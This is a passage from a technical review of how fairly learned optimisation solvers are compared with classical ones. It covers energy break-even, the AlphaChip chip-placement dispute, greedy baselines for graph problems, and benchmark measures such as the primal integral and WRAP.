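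Larger batches saved energy only up to a point. On the server, the energy per instance barely changed between batches of 64 and 512. On the workstation, with 100 customers and 32-bit numbers, a batch of 256 needed more memory than the graphics processor had, and the energy rose from 45.52 to 175.69 J per instance. Small batches need their own measurements, so the 135,000 figure does not apply to a dispatcher who sends instances one at a time.

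The quality requirement matters even more. No network setting met a tolerance of 3 per cent or stricter at either problem size. Some met tolerances between 4 and 7.5 per cent, but the HGS setting that Afifi had selected for each tolerance always used less energy. A network used less energy than HGS only at 10 per cent with 100 customers, where it built a single solution per instance for 0.119 J, against 0.407 J for HGS. Because this saving is so small, the network would need to solve about 103 million instances to save as much energy as its training used.

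### What the energy figures leave out

Afifi did not measure electricity at the wall socket on either machine. On the workstation, Afifi counted the processor and the graphics card for the network, but only the processor for HGS, reasoning that a company running HGS would not buy a graphics card. On the server, the sensor covered a whole module, so the HGS figure included an idle graphics processor. That helps to explain why HGS used 169 J there under the same 10-second limit, and why the break-even point was so much lower. Counting the idle card on the workstation would lower its break-even point from 135,000 to about 121,000 instances.

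The workstation's figures also leave out memory, cooling and losses in the power supply. Afifi estimates the effect of adding a constant 25 watts. Training then uses more energy, but HGS runs for 0.63 seconds per instance and the network for 0.03, so the extra power adds more to HGS's energy use per instance and the threshold falls to about 104,000. The same correction would not help the network against the 10-iteration run, which takes only 0.002 seconds per instance. The measurement problems therefore make the 135,000 figure uncertain, but they do not cast doubt on the result that the short run uses less energy.

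A few measurements are unexplained. In one workstation test with 100 customers and batches of 96, three rounds used between 938 and 2,571 J per instance, while the other two used about 47 J. For several of the other networks, the recorded training energy is incomplete, so their thresholds are lower bounds.

What counts as training affects the break-even point more than any of these errors do. The 4.62 MJ is the average energy used by one training run, and it excludes the search for a good architecture and good training settings. Counting all five of Afifi's runs raises the break-even point to about 677,000 instances. However, the network already met the quality requirement after 60 of its 200 rounds of training, at less than a third of the energy, so someone who had known to stop there would have broken even at about 42,000 instances. Retraining uses more energy, and a network that needs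 it before reaching its break-even point never saves any energy.

### Google's chip placement

A long-running dispute about chip design concerns these choices. A block of a computer chip contains up to a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memory arrays, and millions of small logic cells. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go so that the wires are short and signals arrive on time. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) used reinforcement learning to train a network that places macros one at a time on a grid. The reward is the negative of a proxy cost, a quick estimate that combines wire length, wire congestion and crowding. Google now calls the method AlphaChip.

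The method has two training stages. In pre-training, the network trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's own AI processors, using 20 workers with one graphics processor and ten CPUs each. In fine-tuning, it searched for a good layout of the new block by training on that block for up to 6 hours with 16 workers. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that the method produced layouts "in under six hours" that matched or beat those of human experts, who took months.

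That figure includes fine-tuning but not pre-training. Fine-tuning took up to 96 GPU-hours per block, and pre-training took 960. The academic program RePlAce took under an hour on one CPU. Mirhoseini and colleagues judged its layouts unusable on three of their five test blocks because of late signals or congestion, although its wires were shorter than the network's on three of the five.

The chip-design researcher Igor Markov criticized this accounting in *The False Dawn* (2023) and its revised version, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). Markov argues that "pausing the clock for pre-training" was misleading, because earlier methods have no such stage and Mirhoseini and colleagues did not spread the time it takes over many uses. Markov's strongest point is that a fair comparison must show either better quality in the same running time or equal quality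 in less time. A learned method with extraordinary computing resources should therefore be compared with simulated annealing given the same resources. Markov adds that the simulated annealing in the *Nature* paper lacked useful kinds of move, and that the six hours cover only the macros, while RePlAce and commercial tools place every component.

Leaving out the 48 hours of pre-training is a less serious problem than it seems, at least for Google. On the open-source Ariane processor, the network needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the quality it reached in 6 hours with pre-training. If both runs used 16 workers, pre-training saved 672 worker-hours per block. Pre-training took 960 worker-hours, so the total savings would exceed that by the second block, and Google has used AlphaChip on dozens. But this calculation only compares the network with and without pre-training. For a comparison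 with annealing or RePlAce, the relevant question is whether the network saves any compute per block.

### Two re-evaluations and a reply

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's public code on open chip designs. They did not pre-train the network. Google had not released pre-trained weights, and its documentation described results without pre-training as comparable or better. They ran simulated annealing on 320 CPU threads for 12.5 hours, with different parameter settings on different threads, so the 12.5 hours included its tuning. Communications of the ACM reported their conclusion that human experts and annealing beat the network in most cases.

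Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that this was not a test of their method. Their strongest point concerns pre-training, since a method whose advantage is learning from earlier chips cannot show it if it has never seen one. They compare the test to judging AlphaGo, the Go program, after letting it see no games. They also list differences in computing resources:

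| | *Nature* paper | 2023 re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours | none |
| Processes collecting experience | 512 | 26 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 |

Goldie and colleagues say that the 2023 training runs also stopped too early and that none of the four runs with published training curves had converged. They take an equal budget to mean giving each method the resources it was designed for, while Markov takes it to mean giving both methods the same resources.

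Goldie and colleagues also question the independence of Markov's evidence. Markov relies partly on an internal Google study that gave both methods equal computing time and found that annealing did better. They say that Markov co-wrote that study but did not disclose this in the critique, and that a Google committee found its experiments did not support its conclusions.

Cheng and colleagues repeated their work with a set-up closer to Google's in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They started from the pre-trained weights that Google had released in 2024, raised the number of collecting processes from 26 to 256 and doubled the length of training. They kept eight graphics processors because a 2022 paper from Google's team recommended that number. Goldie and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that more graphics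 processors give better layouts, but the experiment they reproduce from it tested no more than eight.

Cheng and colleagues also improved their annealing. It now runs on 80 threads instead of 320, and at regular intervals it replaces the worst layouts with copies of the best. All threads use one fixed parameter setting, so the measured time no longer includes any work spent finding it. The results below are for BlackParrot, a processor design with 220 macros, in a 45-nanometre technology. CPU-hours count one graphics processor as ten CPUs.

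| Method | Time | CPU-hours | Proxy cost | Wire length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, no pre-training | 56.8 h | 19,100 | 1.057 | 47.8 m |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 64.0 h | 21,500 | 0.970 | 33.2 m |
| Simulated annealing | 11.2 h | 896 | 0.878 | 28.9 m |
| RePlAce | 0.31 h | 0.31 | 1.151 | 26.9 m |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 0.33 h | 2.6 | 1.024 | 23.1 m |
| Human expert | under 12 h | – | 1.263 | 25.9 m |

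Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters. Here it shortened the wires by 30 per cent and let the network handle an enlarged Ariane design with 532 macros, on which training from scratch failed. But on three ordinary versions of Ariane, Cheng and colleagues found that the network reached a good layout about as quickly without pre-training as with it.

On BlackParrot, the pre-trained network used 24 times as many CPU-hours as annealing, not counting the pre-training. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the network's run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36. Part of the difference comes from their set-up, because their machines trained about 2.6 times as slowly as Google's published logs suggest, and they had doubled the training to answer the complaint about convergence. After adjusting for both, the network would still use more than four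 times as many CPU-hours as annealing. Because the network saves no computing time on a block, using it on more blocks can't make up for the time spent on pre-training, so the case for it has to rest on better layouts.

The evidence on that is mixed. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of nine test cases (three designs, each in three chip technologies). AlphaChip won the other three, all on MemPoolGroup, the design with the most logic cells, where it trained for about 90 hours or more and annealing ran for under 12. Cheng and colleagues kept annealing within 12 hours by running a quarter as many iterations as they did for Ariane, and they did not test whether a longer run would have closed the gap. An equal-time test might therefore have favoured annealing there too.

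The pre-trained network also had less total signal delay than annealing in six of nine cases. But this measure is noisy, with a standard deviation more than half its average across nine runs of the network without pre-training on one design. It is also barely correlated with the proxy cost that both methods minimise (the rank correlation is 0.09, where 1 would mean identical rankings), so using more computing to lower the proxy cost would not reliably make a faster chip.

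Google's best evidence for AlphaChip comes from its own chips. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip placed 10, 15 and 25 blocks in three successive generations of Google's AI processors. In a blind comparison on 20 blocks in 2020, engineers preferred its layouts to one commercial tool's by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and to another's by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. The blocks are secret and the software licences forbid publishing such comparisons, so nobody outside Google can repeat the test with a different budget. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the *Nature* results.

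## Do published rankings survive when everything is run again?

Unlike Google's chip blocks, the instances behind most learned solvers are public or easy to generate. Since 2022, several groups have rerun published solvers on common instances, and the learned solvers mostly lost to classical ones. Sometimes the original paper had used a weak baseline or a budget that favored the network. In other cases the new instances were harder than the old ones, or differed from those the network had trained on (distribution shift). A weak baseline or lopsided budget makes the original ranking unreliable, while distribution shift only limits the ranking to the kind of instance the paper tested.

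### A network against greedy algorithms

One much-discussed case began with Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*. Their solver has no training set. It trains a small GNN from scratch on each instance, so its solving time already includes all its training. The GNN gives every vertex *i* a number *p*ᵢ between 0 and 1. For maximum independent set, training minimises

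$$L = -\sum_i p_i + P\sum_{(i,j)} p_i\, p_j$$

where the second sum runs over the edges of the graph. This is the energy that the sampler of Sun and colleagues minimises, with *P* as the penalty for edges inside the set and fractions in place of 0s and 1s. After training, the program rounds each *p*ᵢ to 0 or 1 and removes one end of any edge left inside the set.

Schuetz and colleagues compared the network with the Goemans–Williamson algorithm for maximum cut and the Boppana–Halldórsson algorithm for independent set. Theorists value both algorithms for their guarantees, but their running times grew roughly as *n*^3.5 and *n*^2.9, where *n* is the number of vertices, so they were run only on graphs with up to a few hundred vertices. On larger random graphs, with up to a million vertices, Schuetz and colleagues could compare the network only with theoretical upper bounds. They concluded that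 it "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers".

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, tested a much simpler method on independent set. Their greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the vertex with the fewest remaining neighbours, then deletes it and its neighbours from the graph. On random graphs where every vertex has five neighbours, its sets were 6 per cent larger than the network's. At a million vertices, it ran on a laptop more than 10,000 times as fast as the published times for the network. The table gives set sizes as a fraction of the upper bound.

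| Method | 3 neighbours | 5 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Network, original | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Greedy algorithm | about 0.95 | about 0.93 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| Estimated optimum | 0.990 | 0.987 |

Boettcher (2022), in *Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms*, compared a graph neural network with simple heuristics on maximum cut. On graphs with three neighbours per vertex, the network cut about 1.28 edges per vertex. A random split already cuts 0.75, and measured above that baseline the network was more than 15 per cent short of the best possible result, although its raw figure looks close to the upper bound. Flipping vertices to the other group one at a time, for as long as the cut improved, did almost as well as the network and took only about 0.4*n* flips on a graph of *n* vertices. Another 5*n* flips, each moving one of the vertices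 that fitted worst in its group, reduced the shortfall to about 6 per cent.

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023), in their *Reply to* Boettcher, used a different type of GNN layer, which raised the cut to about 1.337 edges per vertex. That is 4.5 per cent more edges, or 10.8 per cent more after subtracting the edges a random split would cut. They accept that Boettcher's extended greedy search is still about 2 per cent better. In their *Reply to* Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, also from 2023, they made the same change and raised *P* from 2 to 10. The network then matched the greedy algorithm, at about 0.947, on graphs with three neighbours per vertex and stayed slightly behind on graphs with five.

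The disagreement over running time arose from one routine, which checks a chosen set of vertices for leftover edges. The original paper reported that the total time for independent set grew as *n*^1.7. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi assumed that the network took most of this time, because this check should take time proportional to the size of the graph. But the original code compared the graph's edges with every possible pair of chosen vertices, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the set's size. When Schuetz and colleagues replaced this with a single scan of the edges, the total time grew as *n*^0.8, compared with *n*^1.15 for the greedy algorithm.

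The network's smaller exponent does not make it faster on graphs of practical size, though they call its scaling superior. Suppose the greedy algorithm is still 100 times as fast at a million vertices after the fix. With these exponents, its speed advantage falls as *n*^−0.35, so the network would catch up at about 500 billion vertices. An exponent below 1 also cannot hold as graphs keep growing, since any program has to read the whole graph. It probably means the graphics processor still had spare capacity.

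Schuetz and colleagues also correctly point out that they had compared the network with strong heuristics on seven Gset graphs, but both BLS and a tabu search found larger cuts than the network on all seven. The network's reported errors of 0.8 to 1.4 per cent look small partly because the paper divides the shortfall in cut size by the number of edges; as optimality gaps, they are 1.0 to 2.0 per cent. Schuetz and colleagues' better argument is that sparse graphs, with few neighbours per vertex, suit greedy algorithms, and that networks may do better on dense ones. Their evidence for that comes from graph colouring, which neither critic had tested.

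The original mistake was to leave out the simple baselines, and budgets had little to do with it. The network found worse solutions than the greedy algorithms even though it had far more time, so no common time limit could have put it ahead.

### Weak baselines in fluid dynamics

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews the field of learned solvers for the partial differential equations that describe fluids, to see how common this mistake is. The standard programs for these equations divide space into a grid and advance time in small steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Papers on learned solvers usually report how many times faster the network is than such a program.

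McGreivy and Hakim require a fair comparison to follow two rules:

1. Compare the two solvers at equal accuracy or at equal running time.
2. Compare the learned solver with an efficient numerical method.

Papers often break the first rule by timing the network against the program that produced its training data. That program is usually much more accurate than the network and could run faster on a coarser grid. In two dimensions, halving the resolution typically cuts the work about eightfold, because there are a quarter as many cells and half as many time steps. Afifi's vehicle routing study made the equivalent correction by comparing the network with a 10-iteration run of HGS as well as a 10-second one.

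They found 82 articles that compared a learned solver's speed with a standard method's, and 76 of them claimed a win for the learned solver. Of those 76, 60 (79 per cent) had a weak baseline, 14 had a fair one, and 2 were doubtful. By a count of their table, about 40 of the 60 broke the first rule, 25 broke the second, and a few broke both. The most common fault was therefore in the budget, because the classical program spent time on accuracy that the network did not reach. The articles with fair baselines also tended to report smaller speed-ups.

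McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons in ten articles with stronger baselines. In nine, the new baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the old one, and in seven it beat the learned solver. One article had reported a 24-fold speed-up over a simple method on a grid of 100 points, but a higher-order method on 13 points beat its network. Another had reported a speed-up of 40 to 80 times for two-dimensional fluid flow, which also disappeared against a better numerical method.

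The researchers decided for themselves which methods counted as efficient, though they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. The ten re-runs mostly used one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, where classical methods work best, so a learned solver might do better on complicated shapes. But a paper that claims a speed-up on a simple problem still needs a good baseline for that problem.

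### Letting the budget grow with the problem

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi ended their comment by asking for harder test instances. Both also co-wrote the 2026 benchmark by Skenderi and colleagues, which uses random 3-SAT and 4-SAT formulas and random graphs to colour with three or five colours. Its test instances have up to 256 variables or vertices, with densities above and below the threshold where solutions stop existing. Known algorithms can solve large random 3-SAT formulas almost up to that threshold, but on 4-SAT they fail well below it. Skenderi and colleagues complain that earlier papers on learned solvers mostly tested the easier cases.

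The strongest classical heuristic in the benchmark was focused Metropolis search. Like WalkSAT, it picks a random false clause, but it proposes flipping a random variable in that clause. It always accepts a flip that does not increase the number of false clauses. If the flip adds *d* false clauses, it accepts with probability η^*d*, where η is 0.37 for 3-SAT, so it accepts about 14 per cent of flips that add two false clauses.

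On formulas, as on graph colouring, Skenderi and colleagues gave the classical heuristics about the same maximum running time, which allowed 1,000*N* steps for simulated annealing and 100*N* for focused search. Their average running times can still differ, because focused search stops as soon as it finds a solution, while annealing tends to find one only near the end of its cooling schedule.

The networks were NeuroSAT and QuerySAT, a later design that repeatedly proposes an assignment, measures how good it is and uses the result to improve the next one. Skenderi and colleagues ran NeuroSAT with 32, 512 and 2*N* rounds of message passing, where 2*N* equals 32 at 16 variables and 512 at 256. With 32 rounds, the limit used in the comparison with Sparrow's 32 flips, results got worse as formulas grew. Up to 256 variables, 512 and 2*N* rounds gave equivalent results, but 512 rounds wasted time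 on the small formulas, so the team used 2*N* for both networks. Each round covers the whole formula, so the networks' time grows as *N*², as it does for the classical heuristics.

The table gives the percentage of satisfiable formulas each solver solved. A formula counts as satisfiable if any solver, or a much longer run of focused search, found a solution.

| Solver | 3-SAT, up to 256 variables | 3-SAT, 512 and 1,024 | 4-SAT, up to 256 | 4-SAT, 512 and 1,024 |
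|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused search | 99.98 | 99.76 | 95.15 | 98.60 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.75 | 95.28 | 82.61 | 81.32 |
| QuerySAT | 92.38 | 89.56 | 66.57 | 59.98 |
| NeuroSAT | 84.48 | 71.09 | 47.52 | 15.31 |

The networks lost even though they ran for longer. On formulas with 1,024 variables, QuerySAT averaged 134 seconds on 3-SAT and 323 on 4-SAT, NeuroSAT 15 and 25, and focused search 1.8 and 3.8. Limiting the networks to the same time as focused search could only have widened the gap, so they did not lose because they had less time than the classical heuristics.

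Distribution shift explains some of the drop on larger formulas, because both networks had trained only on formulas with up to 256 variables. It does not explain the scores on the smaller formulas, which came from the same generator as the training set. On those formulas, QuerySAT scored 26 percentage points lower on 4-SAT than on 3-SAT, and focused search scored 5 points lower.

A learned method did beat simulated annealing on three-colouring graphs with up to 256 vertices. It was a descendant of the network of Schuetz and colleagues, with a loop that feeds its output back in as an input, and it coloured 92.49 per cent of the colourable graphs, against 90.25 for annealing. Both methods did worse on graphs with 512 and 1,024 vertices, where annealing led by 72.84 per cent to 69.94. Distribution shift cannot explain the reversal, because the network trains afresh on every graph. At 1,024 vertices,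 the network took 61 seconds on a graphics processor and annealing took 66 on one CPU core.

Focused search coloured over 99 per cent of the graphs at both sizes, and took 0.006 seconds on the graphs that Skenderi and colleagues timed. They chose the cooling schedule for annealing because it was simple, so a tuned schedule might have removed the network's narrow win. On five-colouring, the network did worse than annealing at both sizes.

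Some of the learned solvers' results come from rewritten code. The published QuerySAT program returned no usable colourings, so Skenderi and colleagues wrote their own version, which solved only 63 per cent of the small three-colouring graphs. That score is therefore weak evidence of how well the original design could do. They also rebuilt the looped network, because its inventors had not released their code.

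They also ran focused search without a limit, on graphs built to have at least one five-colouring, to find out how much time hard instances need. With an average of 12.5 neighbours per vertex, the typical number of steps levelled off at roughly 3,200 as the graphs got larger. At 13.0 neighbours it grew almost in proportion to the size of the graph. At 13.5, close to the limit of about 13.7 where solutions run out, it grew faster than any power of the size. A fixed step limit that is ample at 12.5 neighbours will therefore fail at 13.0 once the graphs are large enough, whether the solver is a classical heuristic or a network.

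### An hour for every solver

Random formulas are a narrow test. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark since revised, collects instances of eight problems from competitions and public libraries. The problems include independent set, the travelling salesman problem, vehicle routing, facility location and scheduling. Each has an easy set, which good classical solvers can now handle, and a hard set of mostly open instances. Every solver got one hour per instance on one CPU core, and the networks also got a graphics processor, which favoured them.

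LEHD, a network that builds a tour city by city, had a reported gap of 0.72 per cent on a standard set of random travelling salesman instances. On FrontierCO, its gap was 10.23 per cent on the easy set, with 1,002 to 18,512 cities, and 76.84 per cent on the hard set, with up to 10 million cities. A change of definition did not cause the increase, because Feng and colleagues define the gap to be at most 100 per cent, which gives smaller values for large gaps than the definition in routing papers.

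Feng and colleagues attribute the networks' poor results on the easy set to distribution shift. Earlier studies had typically trained and tested networks on synthetic instances of the same size, whereas the instances in this set vary in both size and layout. The classical solver LKH-3 had an average gap of 0.03 per cent on them, so they are not difficult in themselves. LEHD typically ran for longer than LKH-3 on this set, so lack of time does not explain its results either.

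The gaps on the hard set have several causes. A solver that returns no tour within the hour scores a gap of 100 per cent, so timeouts account for part of LEHD's 76.84 per cent. A longer timeout would not have helped much on the largest instances. In its fastest mode, LEHD took 6 seconds for 1,002 cities and 4,767 seconds for 18,512, which is about 800 times as long for 18 times as many cities. If that trend continued, 10 million cities would take centuries.

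Feng and colleagues also ran the solvers in fast mode, because researchers often present networks as quick heuristics and forget that classical solvers can stop early too. The table shows three instances. SIL is a newer network designed for very large instances.

| Cities | LKH-3 | DIFUSCO | SIL | LEHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,002 | 0.70% in 0.2 s | 4.25% in 3 s | 0.82% in 27 s | 17.02% in 6 s |
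| 4,461 | 0.76% in 1 s | 3.50% in 34 s | 2.64% in 39 s | 16.00% in 81 s |
| 18,512 | 1.22% in 5 s | 30.67% in 266 s | 5.56% in 41 s | 29.64% in 4,767 s |

On pr1002, an instance with 1,002 cities, SIL's tour was nearly as short as LKH-3's but took more than 100 times as long to find. LKH-3 found shorter tours than every network, in less time, on all three instances. Changing the time limit therefore cannot reverse the ranking, unless the limit is too short for LKH-3 to finish.

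The networks can also struggle on smaller problems. Feng and colleagues added a version of the travelling salesman problem in which the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. Its hard instances have only 323 to 932 cities, yet a network designed for such problems ran for the full hour allowed and had a gap of 15.46 per cent, compared with 0.08 per cent for LKH-3.

Feng and colleagues removed the networks to test whether they contributed anything. On the easy travelling salesman set, 2-opt alone had a gap of 20.09 per cent, compared with 4.19 for DIFUSCO followed by 2-opt. On facility location, SCIP alone had a gap of 6.50 per cent, compared with 3.22 for SCIP with the branching network of Gasse and colleagues. Both networks helped, but they were paired with weak searches. On the same sets, LKH-3 and Gurobi had gaps of 0.03 and 0.00 per cent respectively. In an earlier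 comparison that used a stronger search than 2-opt, SoftDist's simple formula came fairly close to DIFUSCO. On the hard facility location set, three different branching networks all had a gap of 55.35 per cent, probably because the solver didn't get far enough in an hour for the branching decisions to matter.

### Wins by programs that language models wrote

The clearest wins over classical solvers in FrontierCO came from programs that large language models wrote. On the easy independent set instances, programs from the Self-Refine and ReEvo methods had gaps of 1.30 and 1.44 per cent, against 1.51 for KaMIS. On the hard vehicle routing set, a program from FunSearch had a gap of 6.52 per cent, against 6.74 for HGS.

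These margins are small. Self-Refine's gap had a standard deviation of 3.89 percentage points across instances, and the hard routing set has only ten instances. The programs for independent set also used the whole hour, while KaMIS, under the same limit, typically finished in under four minutes. The hour excludes the 64 rounds each method got to improve its programs on practice instances. The methods were also erratic. FunSearch's program for the hard travelling salesman set had a gap of 35.82 per cent, against 2.89 per cent for LKH-3.

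The winning programs do not run a neural network when they solve an instance. Self-Refine's program shrinks the graph by kernelization, then uses an exact or local search, depending on what is left. FunSearch's program is an iterated local search. Both programs work like classical heuristics, although language models wrote them, so a step or a second means much the same for them as for HGS. Self-Refine used o4-mini, a 2025 model that OpenAI has long since surpassed, so these results have probably aged faster than the rest of the benchmark.

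### Testing networks on familiar graphs

FrontierCO changes the instances and the budget at the same time. Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, removed most of the distribution shift. They trained each learned solver for independent set on 4,000 random graphs and tested it on new graphs from the same generator, with the same number of vertices and the same average number of neighbours. (They made a few exceptions for a network too large to train on the bigger graphs.)

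KaMIS ran on one CPU thread with a 24-hour limit. The learned solvers had a data-centre GPU and up to 96 hours for training. The table gives the average size of the sets found on eight graphs of each kind. LwD is a reinforcement-learning solver from 2020, and the sampler is the untrained one by Sun and colleagues.

| Vertices, average neighbours | Greedy | KaMIS | Sampler | LwD | DIFUSCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
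| 300, 30 | 44.50 | 47.88 | 47.62 | 46.88 | 43.88 |
| 1,000, 10 | 303.25 | 316.13 | 315.62 | 311.25 | 303.88 |
| 1,000, 100 | 60.63 | 66.63 | 66.50 | 63.88 | 55.38 |
| 3,000, 30 | 451.88 | 493.13 | 491.62 | 473.25 | 413.38 |

KaMIS beat both learned solvers on all four kinds of graph, and the oldest learned solver in the study beat most of the newer ones. In this experiment, the sampler stayed within 1 per cent of KaMIS, so distribution shift cannot explain the networks' losses. Nearly every method, including the greedy one, did equally well on collections of real graphs, because those graphs were small or sparse and therefore easy.

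On graphs with 1,000 vertices, LwD fell further behind KaMIS as density rose, although Schuetz and colleagues had suggested that dense graphs would favour networks. The gap was 1.5 per cent at 10 neighbours per vertex, 3.3 per cent at 30 and 4.1 per cent at 100. Wu and colleagues did not test the network of Schuetz and colleagues, but they tested a close relative, PCQO, which minimises a similar quadratic loss by gradient descent without a GNN. PCQO beat the greedy algorithm at 10 and 30 neighbours and fell just behind it at 100. It is sensitive to its settings, and Wu and colleagues say that a longer search for good ones might improve it.

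KaMIS could use up to a day on each graph, although it often finished much sooner, while a trained network may answer in seconds. The experiment therefore does not show which would find the larger set in, say, ten seconds. The greedy algorithm offers a fairer comparison, because it does very little work per vertex and, like the learned solvers, was given 20 attempts, of which the best counted. On the graphs with 1,000 vertices and 100 neighbours each, its sets were 9 per cent larger than DIFUSCO's.

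## What does a fair comparison protocol look like?

A solver's score at one time limit does not show how it would have scored at another. Measures that cover the solver's whole run avoid this problem. Researchers can also have a neutral organiser run all the solvers under the same rules, as competitions do. Neither step makes up for a weak baseline or shows what the network contributes, so a fair protocol needs further controls.

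### The area under the gap curve

Let *z*(*t*) be the cost of the best solution a solver has found by time *t*, and *z*\* the best known cost. Researchers in integer programming usually measure the primal gap:

$$p(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the solver has no solution yet} \\ \dfrac{z(t) - z^*}{\max(|z(t)|,\,|z^*|)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a tour of length 206 and a best known length of 200, this gives 2.9 per cent instead of 3, because the divisor is the larger of the two lengths. An anytime curve for a test set plots the mean of *p*(*t*) over all instances against *t*.

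The primal integral is the area under this curve up to a time limit *T*:

$$P(T) = \int_0^T p(t)\,dt = \sum_i p(t_{i-1})\,(t_i - t_{i-1})$$

The *t*ᵢ are the moments when the solver found a better solution, with 0 as the first and *T* as the last. Achterberg, Berthold and Hendel introduced the measure in *Rounding and Propagation Heuristics for Mixed Integer Programming*, and Berthold used it in *Measuring the impact of primal heuristics* to compare five leading solvers. Dividing the integral by *T* gives the average gap during the run. In the chapter *Introduction and Concepts*, Berthold, Lodi and Salvagnin (2025) interpret this average as the quality users can expect if they stop the solver at an arbitrary moment.

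Simpler measures have drawbacks. The time to the first solution doesn't reflect its quality. On 23 of 87 instances in a standard benchmark, setting every variable to its lowest (or highest) value gives a legal but usually worthless solution. The time to the optimal solution doesn't account for slightly worse solutions that the solver may have found long before. The time to reach a given gap depends on an arbitrary choice of gap.

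In an invented example, two solvers both start at a 100 per cent gap. Solver A reaches a 4 per cent gap after 1 second and never improves on it. Solver B reaches 10 per cent after 0.1 seconds and 0.5 per cent after 30 seconds.

| Time limit | Integral for A | Integral for B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 1 × 1 + 0.04 × 19 = 1.76 | 1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 19.9 = 2.09 |
| 60 s | 1 × 1 + 0.04 × 59 = 3.36 | 1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 29.9 + 0.005 × 30 = 3.24 |

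A smaller integral is better, so A wins at 20 seconds and B at 60. B also wins at limits below 14.5 seconds, and A leads only from there to about 57 seconds, so the ranking still depends on *T*. The integral also understates the difference between the final solutions. After 60 seconds B's gap is an eighth of A's, but its integral is only 4 per cent smaller because B had a poor solution for the first half of the run.

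The value assigned to having no solution also matters. More than half of A's integral at 20 seconds comes from the first second, before A had found anything. If having no solution counted as a gap of 10 per cent instead of 100, the integrals at 60 seconds would be 2.46 for A and 3.15 for B, and A would win. Learned solvers that have to load a network before producing a first answer are sensitive to this choice. A paper that reports primal integrals should therefore give the time limit, the starting value and the curve.

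### Scoring against a simple solver

Thyssens and colleagues wanted a score that also shows how much a solver gains over a simple method. Their base solver builds routes with the Clark–Wright savings algorithm from 1964 and improves them with simulated annealing. At each moment they compute the relative performance improvement (RPI):

$$\mathrm{RPI}(t) = \frac{\min\{z(t),\, z_{\text{base}}(t)\} - z^*}{z_{\text{base}}(t) - z^*}$$

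The RPI is 1 while the solver has no solution or a worse one than the base solver, and 0 once it matches the best known cost. The weighted relative average performance (WRAP) is the average of the RPI over the time budget:

$$\mathrm{WRAP} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \mathrm{RPI}(t)\,dt$$

Suppose the base solver has a gap of 8 per cent throughout the earlier example. A's RPI drops to 0.5 after one second, while B's stays at 1 until 30 seconds and then falls to about 0.06. At a 60-second limit, WRAP is 0.51 for A and 0.53 for B, so A ranks ahead of B, reversing their order under the primal integral. B's early solution doesn't improve its WRAP because the base solver had a better one.

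Thyssens and colleagues tested vehicle routing solvers on 19 sets of instances with a budget of 2.4 seconds per customer, or 240 seconds for 100 customers. These are the averages for six of them:

| Solver | Final gap | Average gap during the run | WRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGS | 0.004% | 0.027% | 0.023 |
| FILO | 0.175% | 0.25% | 0.077 |
| LKH | 0.58% | 0.75% | 0.19 |
| NeuroLKH | 0.67% | 0.92% | 0.23 |
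| POMO with simulated annealing | 3.62% | 3.65% | 0.73 |
| Base solver | 4.18% | 4.23% | 0.97 |

All three measures give the same order here, because the differences between the solvers are large. (FILO is another specialised classical heuristic.)

WRAP also has a weakness. On one set of 378 small instances, HGS had the smallest final and average gaps of all solvers, but its WRAP was 0.291, against 0.027 for FILO. That set accounts for two-thirds of HGS's average score. The division in the RPI may be responsible, because when the base solver is almost optimal on an instance, a tiny difference in cost changes the RPI as much as a large difference does on other instances.

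Thyssens and colleagues also object that the primal integral encourages solvers to find their last solution close to the time limit. This is not true of the definition above, because finding the same solution earlier always makes the integral smaller.

### Measures based on solving time

For satisfiability, or for a user who needs routes within 1 per cent of the best known, it makes more sense to fix the result and measure the time. A time-to-target plot does this for one instance. The researcher runs the solver *n* times with different random seeds, notes when each run reaches the target, sorts the times and plots the *i*-th one at a probability of (*i* − ½)/*n*. Aiex, Resende and Ribeiro (2005), in *tttplots*, provide a program for this. It assumes an exponential distribution, shifted by a minimum time:

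$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t-\mu)/\lambda} \quad \text{for } t \ge \mu$$

*F*(*t*) is the probability of having reached the target by time *t*, μ is the shortest possible time and λ is the average time needed beyond that. Start-up work, such as loading a network, increases μ. The following example is invented:

| | Heuristic (μ = 0, λ = 20 s) | Network (μ = 5 s, λ = 5 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 20 s | 10 s |
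| Chance of success by 5 s | 22% | 0% |
| Chance of success by 10 s | 39% | 63% |
| Average time for the first of ten copies | 2 s | 5.5 s |

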